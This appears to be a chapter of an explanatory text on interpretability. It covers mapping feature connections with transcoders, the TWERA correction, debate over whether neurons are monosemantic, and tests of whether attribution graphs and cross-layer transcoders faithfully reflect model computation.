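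## Can the connections be mapped for all inputs at once?

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but a map of the fixed connections between features would cover them all. Transcoders seem to offer such a map because the virtual weight between two features (how strongly the earlier feature's output feeds into the later feature's input) is the same for every prompt.

Virtual weights leave out links through attention heads, which vary from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many of the largest direct connections never affect what the model does.

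### Interference between unrelated features

A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. One feature's decoder vector therefore almost always overlaps somewhat with another's encoder vector, even if the two features are unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. If two features are never active together, even a large virtual weight between them has no effect.

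Chance alone can produce large overlaps. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and the vectors all have length one and random directions. A typical virtual weight is then about 0.03 in size, but with 10 million earlier features, the largest one into a given later feature would be about 0.17. A real connection with a weight of 0.1 would rank below roughly 8,000 accidental ones.

Ameisen and colleagues saw interference in their 18-layer model when they examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

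### Correcting for co-activation

One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the two features are together. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the activations of the source and the target, and averages taken over a large sample of text, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. A simpler version gives equal weight to every token where the target is active, but weak activations often have several unrelated meanings, so TWERA gives them less weight.

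Suppose a sample has ten tokens and a "say a game name" feature is active on two of them, with activations of 1 and 3. Its average activation is 0.4. A "board games" feature has an activation of 2 on both of those tokens, so the average product is (1 × 2 + 3 × 2)/10 = 0.8 and the fraction is 0.8/0.4 = 2. If the virtual weight is 0.5, the corrected weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The table adds three other made-up sources.

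| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation on the target's two tokens | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Board games" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "Tax law" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "English text", equally active on all ten tokens | 0.06 | 20 | 1.2 |
| "Not about games" | −3 | 0 | 0 |

"Tax law" has the largest positive virtual weight, but the correction removes it. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar improvement for the real feature. Many more of its top connections were interpretable after the correction, and the list still included the two clearest entries from before (another feature for game names and one for Ultimate frisbee).

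The "English text" row shows a fault in the method. This feature has a tiny virtual weight but comes first because it is always strongly active. It adds 1.2 to the target's input whether or not the target fires, so it can't explain why the target fires on some tokens and not others. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights became large after the correction. The correction therefore filters out interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important.

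The correction also handles suppression badly. The "not about games" feature suppresses the target so thoroughly that the two are never active together, and it therefore gets a score of zero, the same as "tax law". A suppressing feature gets a nonzero score only if the target sometimes stays active despite it. This could hide important links, such as those through which "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features.

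### A map of two-digit addition

Researchers can also reduce interference by mapping only the features a model uses for one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least 10 prompts and examined the uncorrected virtual weights between them. Their published map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, which allows at most about 4.3 million pairs.

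The plot of a feature's activity over all the prompts completely describes what the feature does on this task. Most connections in the map made sense given the plots of the two features they joined.

For all the sums, the map shows the same order of steps as the graph for 36+59. Features for one of the numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Many features also act directly on the output. For example, the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" promotes all answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

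These features only partly support the account that models add numbers by combining angles on circles. Many look like coarse or fine versions of that method. But some important ones respond to numbers or sums that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and periodic functions don't describe these. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of the less important features, which repeat roughly periodically and are harder to interpret, may be artifacts of how the model represents numbers.

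Some interference remains even when the task is restricted. The map could include a large virtual weight between a feature for sums near 20 and one for sums near 180, even if the two are never active on the same prompt. The map also leaves out the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the "=" sign. The researchers intervened on features for the prompt 36+59, so the evidence for most of the map's other links comes from the weights and the plots. For most behaviours, nobody can list all the inputs as the researchers did for addition.

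### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The weights also connect each feature to the vocabulary and to the attention heads. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng use these connections to describe SAE features without running the model on any text. For a feature with encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$, they compute two scores for every token $v$:

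$$\text{recognition}_v = e\cdot w_v, \qquad \text{prediction}_v = \mathrm{norm}(d)\cdot u_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the token's embedding, $u_v$ is its column in the unembedding, and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. A high recognition score means that the token tends to switch the feature on. A high prediction score means that the feature raises the token's logit. They also multiply $d$ by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. This shows whether the feature changes what a position looks for or how much attention it attracts.

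Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by their prediction scores, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified on average, and the rate was higher near the first and last layers than in the middle.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores changed in opposite directions across the layers. Almost no features in the first layers predicted a coherent set of tokens, but over half did in the last layer. By recognition score, many features in the early layers were semantic, but hardly any were after the first third of the model. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the two scores are much more alike in that model.

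The percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it changed little when they moved the cut-offs, especially for the prediction scores.

They also removed semantic features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama on the prompts that activated them most. The logit of each feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed a non-semantic feature of matched size. Some difference is expected, because they selected features that point towards particular tokens. But the result shows that later layers don't usually cancel the effect.

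Most features in the Gemma models failed the test, so a list of tokens wouldn't describe them well. Some of them may mainly direct attention, and Liu and Deng report that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers. Their method connects features to the model's input, its output and the next layer's heads, but it doesn't connect features in different layers to each other, which a full map would require.

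### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers instead train a transformer with most of its weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then remove the parts of the model that the task doesn't need and study the small circuit that remains.

Zero weights reduce interference directly. Suppose the stream has 1,000 coordinates, and each neuron reads from 10 and writes to 10, chosen at random. In about 90% of pairs, the earlier neuron writes to none of the coordinates the later one reads from, so the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. With zero weights, individual coordinates can also acquire meanings, because rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero.

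The main drawback is that a model with fewer connections performs worse at the same size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but OpenAI had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also come from specially trained models, so they don't directly explain the models people already use.

### Do neurons already have one main job?

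Researchers might not need new features or new training methods if a model's own neurons are understandable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that neurons mostly are understandable in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

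Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. These cases are useful evidence because the description "cats and cars" would not predict them.

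Other neurons don't have one such property, and Cammarata explains many of them by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern during training and then branches out to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

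The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length on his blog thezvi, gives the estimates:

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's assessment |
|---|---|
| about 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | Two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | Not yet understood |

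The word "pole" suggests the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If that is the meaning, a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clean units, even when the two are unrelated. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that, with newer AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the uncertainty is mostly about what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from 1.7% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen as a like-for-like improvement.

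### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he considers several of the essay's examples still polysemantic and doesn't think the work changes the big picture much. The definition matters for the "iy" neuron, whose history connects "iy" to "do it yourself", because a researcher who sees it fire still has to work out which of the two is in the text.

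Cammarata replies that researchers should think of a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar. He also argues that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. In one model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing encoded strings. He thought it was an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the strings and found words with "pr".

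This example also shows a danger, because a researcher who keeps looking can often find something that connects a list of examples. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that discusses the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and explains it by saying that Italy produces them all. A good test would be to write down the explanation first, then use it to predict where the neuron will and won't fire in new text.

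According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), an article from the news aggregator Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

Another objection is that features can't each have their own neuron if a model has more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. This is true, but nobody knows how many features a large model has, and the argument doesn't require the features that share a neuron to be unrelated. Features can also share a neuron through recursive generalisation.

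*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse MLP with 8,192, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This shows that a model could compress many specialised neurons into fewer, but not that large language models do so in the way the superposition hypothesis describes.

The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't settle the matter either, because such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues note. Bricken and colleagues used the example of a single on-off neuron to show that neurons can also mix meanings for other reasons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in trained models. Cammarata could therefore be right that researchers overestimated superposition, even if some of it remains.

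### What would change for tracing

If most neurons have one main function, researchers could use them as the nodes of a circuit. They wouldn't need to train transcoders, and the graph would have no error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons compute the MLPs' actual outputs. Arora and colleagues already trace circuits this way. The virtual weights between neurons would also describe the original model rather than a substitute for it.

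Labelling the neurons would be a large task, but Cammarata expects it to get easier as it progresses, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of those connected to it. He thinks a neuron often serves to control a region of the network, so he suggests asking what it lets through and what it blocks. That would make suppression more important, which co-activation weights detect poorly.

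Interference would remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, because neurons far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions and their output vectors would have to overlap. Two such neurons could have a large virtual weight between them but never fire on the same text. A map of neurons would therefore also need some correction for co-activation, and it would still have to account for attention.

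Labels for strong activations may also be incomplete, since neurons in Gemma 3 4B were harder to interpret across their full range of activations. Nanda makes a related point, reported by Hindustan Times, that even a neuron that clearly detects pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks directly for such combinations by searching for small groups of neurons that support the same computation on many prompts, without anyone choosing the behaviour first. It found thousands of groups in Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic.

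On 10.3% of new prompts, in at least one layer, a group of at most 128 of the layer's 14,336 MLP neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The tests apply to single layers, so they don't explain how earlier layers produced the group's inputs. On the other prompts, the model may use larger groups or spread the work over several layers, or the search may have missed the right neurons.

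## Do traced circuits match what the model does?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which reproduces the original model's output on one prompt by construction, but the original model may reach that output through different steps. To check for this, researchers change something inside the original model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

### How well graphs predict the effect of a change

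Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, which includes multi-step paths, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

They also tested the links between features. Each time they ablated a feature, they measured how much later features' activations changed and compared this with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

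This correlation tests only whether the influences and the measured effects rank in the same order. For example, a feature might have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three later features, and removing it might change their activations by 20%, 5% and 1%. The rankings agree, so the correlation is 1, even though the first effect is four times the second and the first influence is less than twice the second. The test also ignores whether each activation rises or falls, because influence has no sign.

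Part of the agreement results from the test's design. The researchers used constrained patching and fixed the MLP outputs at the ablated feature's layer and the next two layers, so direct effects within that range almost have to match the graph.

A second difficulty is that removing a single feature often does nothing. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested this with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two small open models and found that most features had no effect when removed. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had one. The paper attributes this to redundancy. A method that ranked features by these effects had to order the rest at random, and its circuits stopped improving as they grew. If removing a feature has no effect, that is therefore poor evidence that a traced link is wrong.

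In their broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They froze attention patterns in both models, made the same change at one token, and measured its effect on the activations at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

These two figures fit together. If the responses $u$ and $v$ have the same length and an angle $\theta$ between them, then

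$$\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = 2-2\cos\theta = 2-1.6 = 0.4.$$

The replacement's response is thus roughly the right size after one layer but points about 37 degrees away from the original's.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a large change makes the residual stream vector longer, and normalisation then scales it down. The local replacement model keeps the old scale factors, so it doesn't dampen the change.

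Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their responses to changes matched the model's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had cosine similarities close to those of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The PLTs' squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster than in CLTs.

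A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to the effects of a change a few layers later, but a poor one many layers later. Tests on particular circuits, such as the Dallas circuit, were more successful partly because they were less demanding. The researchers changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at whether later features went up or down, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

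### A circuit with known steps

In a real language model, nobody knows the true steps well enough to check a graph against them. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore built a tiny model by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

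$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads only the results of the first:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| $a, b$ | $c, d$ | First-layer neurons that fire | Their sum | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | $e$ and $g$ | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | $e$ | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

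Every value has its own coordinate in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features ever activated.

Four of the eight each recognise one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. A unit that does this for the first row of the table is

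$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3),$$

which equals 1 on that row and 0 on the other 15 inputs. When it fires, it can write $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ to the second's. The other four features detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching outputs.

The CLT computes $i$ from the inputs in a single step, but in the real model $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. If a researcher sets those four to zero before the second layer reads them, $i$ is always zero. This deletion test separates a multi-step circuit from cross-layer superposition. The CLT gets the wrong result, because its lookup features would still write $i = 1$.

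PLTs trained on the same model also reconstructed it perfectly, and they kept both steps. Their second-layer encoder read only the four intermediate values and activated only when the whole expression was true.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length one to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

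$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt N.$$

As long as the penalty is roughly proportional to this length, one feature that writes to 16 layers gets a penalty of 4, and 16 equally active features that each write to one layer get a total penalty of 16. The gap is wider for strongly active features because the tanh in the penalty limits how much any one feature can add.

The penalty does little to discourage the shortcut, even though a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. The penalty applies only to the features active on a given input, not to the size of the dictionary, so a lookup table with thousands of entries adds little to it if only one or two are active at a time. The early features are also already active, because the CLT uses them to reconstruct the early layers, so letting them write to later layers as well adds little further penalty.

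Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the same discount lets a CLT merge repeated features, such as the Copenhagen chain. A feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look exactly like a shortcut that skips layers 1 to 9.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of PLTs with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The researchers also trained the PLTs jointly, but these had similar numbers of active features at every layer, so the skew does not come from the activations themselves.

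They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT and a set of PLTs that others had trained. For each graph, they computed how much of the positive edge weight came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e},$$

where $E_\ell$ contains the positive edges from features in layer $\ell$ and $w_e$ is an edge's weight. With PLTs, $C(n)$ rose roughly in a straight line. With the CLT, it jumped almost to its maximum by layer 1. The number of prompts is unclear, because the authors' online write-up gives it as 60 in the text and 45 in a caption.

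We would expect both results whether CLTs skip steps or correctly merge features that persist. The results show that the two kinds of transcoder divide the computation differently, but they don't show which division is right.

The concentration in the first layer may also depend on the model or the training method. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features on each token across all 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. The average number kept peaked at 14.4 in layer 16. A CLT trained with JumpReLU, the usual activation function, peaked in the same layer.

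However, the early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error warranted (13.8 in layer 3), and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to the low penalty for writing to later layers, as Lange and colleagues had. This CLT reconstructed only the last nine layers worse than a CLT with 10 active features in every layer did.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

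In one case, the two kinds of transcoder led to different conclusions about what a model does. The MIT licence, a short text included with much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". After "and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

The PLT graph contains two groups of late features. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, such as "edit" and "build". "Sell" is the word both groups promote. On this account, the model applies general grammar rules and adds a correction from memory.

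The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", but Lange and colleagues found nothing in it matching the verb group. The graph's main features connect almost directly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. If the graph is right, the model is reproducing a memorised licence.

The verb features also activate outside the licence. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set them to −0.7 times their strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same change shifted its predictions to words such as "publishing" and "licensing". These results are good evidence that the features can control the tense of the next word, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them to complete the real licence,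 because memory alone might be enough when the features are left unchanged.

A reader of the online write-up objected that the CLT might just have missed one feature in this case. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, since the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features in the middle of a computation. One prompt isn't enough to show how often that happens. They had also noticed, but couldn't explain, that CLTs do badly on memorised text, so the licence may be an unusually hard case.

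### Does the path matter if the answer is right?

Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new kinds of input, and suggested giving the toy model inputs other than 1 and −1.

Take $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original model, $e = 2$ and the other three neurons output zero, so $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. The model therefore classifies the expression as true, although $c$ XOR $d$ is false. The earlier lookup unit gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2+1+1-1-3) = 0$, and its three counterparts for the other true inputs also give zero, so the two-step account predicts this error but the lookup account does not.

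Lange and colleagues found the suggestion interesting but consider faithfulness a stricter requirement. Two systems could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A description of how one works would still be wrong about the other. Changing an intermediate result would reveal the difference, and researchers who trace circuits usually want to be able to make such changes.

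### When per-layer transcoders are wrong

Lange and colleagues concede that the PLT may be wrong about the licence. Gemma might have memorised the text, in which case the PLT has added intermediate steps that the model doesn't use. They also note that a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for a realistic number.

PLTs can diverge less from the model's mechanism, because each one has to match the residual stream after a single nonlinear step. But Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case involving absolute values and repeated training data where transcoders do depart from the true mechanism.

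For example, suppose an MLP outputs the absolute values of three numbers, using the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for each. On the input (1, −2, 3), three neurons fire. If this exact input is very common in the training data, a transcoder can use one active feature instead of three by learning a feature that detects the input and outputs (1, 2, 3). The output is correct, but a trace would show a memorised answer where the MLP applies a general rule.

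This kind of error makes a computation look more memorised than it is, so it can't explain why the PLTs showed general verb features on a text as common as the MIT licence. The PLTs could still be wrong in some other way.

### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to how researchers train CLTs, none of which they had tested systematically:

- **Separate penalties.** Adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of taking the length of the joined vector, would raise the cost of writing to $N$ layers from $\sqrt N$ to $N$.
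- **A limited range.** Each feature could write only to, say, the next five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, but it would split features that really persist for longer.
- **A penalty for uneven layers.** This would discourage CLTs from concentrating active features in early layers, but might force them to invent features where a layer does little.
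- **A reward for tracking neurons.** Features would have to correlate with the activity of the model's own neurons at each layer, not just reconstruct its output.

They considered separate penalties the most promising. Another researcher later tried a version of this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and reported little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The features' strengths also varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune. The tanh may partly explain the poor result. It caps the penalty for each feature, so a strongly active feature gets about the same penalty however the lengths inside the tanh are added up.

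The remedy would not help CLTs without a sparsity penalty, such as the one by Zhuo and colleagues. Their method gives each active feature one of 360 places, regardless of how many layers it writes to. It also scores each feature by its activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vector, so writing to more layers improves a feature's chance of getting a place.

### What graphs leave out

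Even if every step in a graph is correct, the graph can omit other steps the model takes, and error nodes mark some of these gaps. In the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the replacement score averaged 0.62 over 100 prompts, so on average 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

The gaps are larger in the middle layers than in the first few. With the same number of active features in every layer, the CLT left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the number vary between layers lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Researchers have found the most abstract features in the middle layers of other models, so the most interesting parts of the graphs may also be the least complete.

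Ameisen and colleagues also often omit features from their published diagrams that are necessary but uninformative, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. They did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining features explain.

Graphs also omit suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" features that "known answer" features switch off in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 2 from features that are active in every conversation and −3 from "known answer" features. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive and has no node. The graph can show what promotes the answer but not why the model didn't decline to answer. This matters most when the model invents an answer, because the explanation is whatever kept the "can't answer" feature off.

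Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding such features among tens of millions of inactive ones by looking for those that are "one ablation away" from being active. On a 30-token prompt with 235 active features per token, this would take about 7,000 ablations. It would also miss any feature that two others suppress, if either alone is enough to keep it inactive.

### Features that are too narrow

A graph can also contain the right steps at the wrong level of detail. No single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, an example of feature splitting. The transcoder might have separate features for "during" after a war, a meal and a pregnancy, even if the model prepares the word in only one way.

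Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is general. The graphs for two of the prompts might share no "during" feature, so a researcher could conclude that the model uses a different mechanism for each. Grouping the split features into supernodes solves this problem within a single prompt, but the features in each group change from prompt to prompt.

Feature absorption is a related problem in which a narrow feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a transcoder could learn a feature for all American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A graph for a prompt about New York would then lack the general feature, even though the model may treat New York like any other American city.

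Smaller transcoders split features less but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect a solution to need dictionaries with several levels of generality, and other researchers have proposed SAEs of this kind.

### A check against a known mechanism

GPT-2 small can partly stand in for a model whose steps are known. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that promote years after the first one and suppress earlier years, and confirmed this with interventions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced the same prompt with a CLT of 589,824 features.

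They took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely next tokens, then varied the first year and measured which second years each feature promoted. The table shows some of the results, with each year shortened to its last two digits.

| First years for which the feature has an effect | Second years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | 11 to about 30 |
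| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, while suppressing higher ones |
| Odd years | Even years |

Several features promote later years, as the neurons do. But the highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" promotes them almost regardless of the first year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Others cover such a narrow range that they look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a comparison. The fourth feature in the table works against the task, as did one of the features that Dunefsky and colleagues found.

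The last feature in the table had no counterpart in the 2023 study. It also fires on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Goodfire counts it as a discovery, but the CLT might be dividing up the computation differently from the model.

The replication is weak evidence for or against faithfulness. The researchers selected features on one prompt, and a prompt about 1711 is bound to turn up features that matter for years near 11. They suspect that averaging over many prompts would give a cleaner circuit. For several features, the years in the table don't match the text that activates the feature most. For example, the feature that affects only the first year 11 fires before many different numbers below 30. The method of measuring which years a feature promotes may not suit features that write at many layers, because it comes from work on neurons, which write to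 the stream once.

### A check against random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature with a clear label shows that a method has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights.

To score a feature, one language model writes a description of it from example texts. A language model then judges whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fit that description. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. In the smallest models, features from the trained version scored higher. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. The scores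 then fell to near chance.

A likely explanation is that text already has sparse structure. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces a distinctive vector, and random layers scramble it the same way each time. An SAE can then find a direction that stands for the word, and the description "fires on 'serendipitous'" is accurate.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 2 bits for a feature that fires equally on four. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers build more abstract features.

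The study covered SAEs, not transcoders or attribution graphs. It still weakens one common argument for a traced circuit, that its features are easy to label, especially in early layers, where many features respond to single words. A similar control for attribution graphs would train transcoders on a random model and measure how far the completeness and replacement scores fall.
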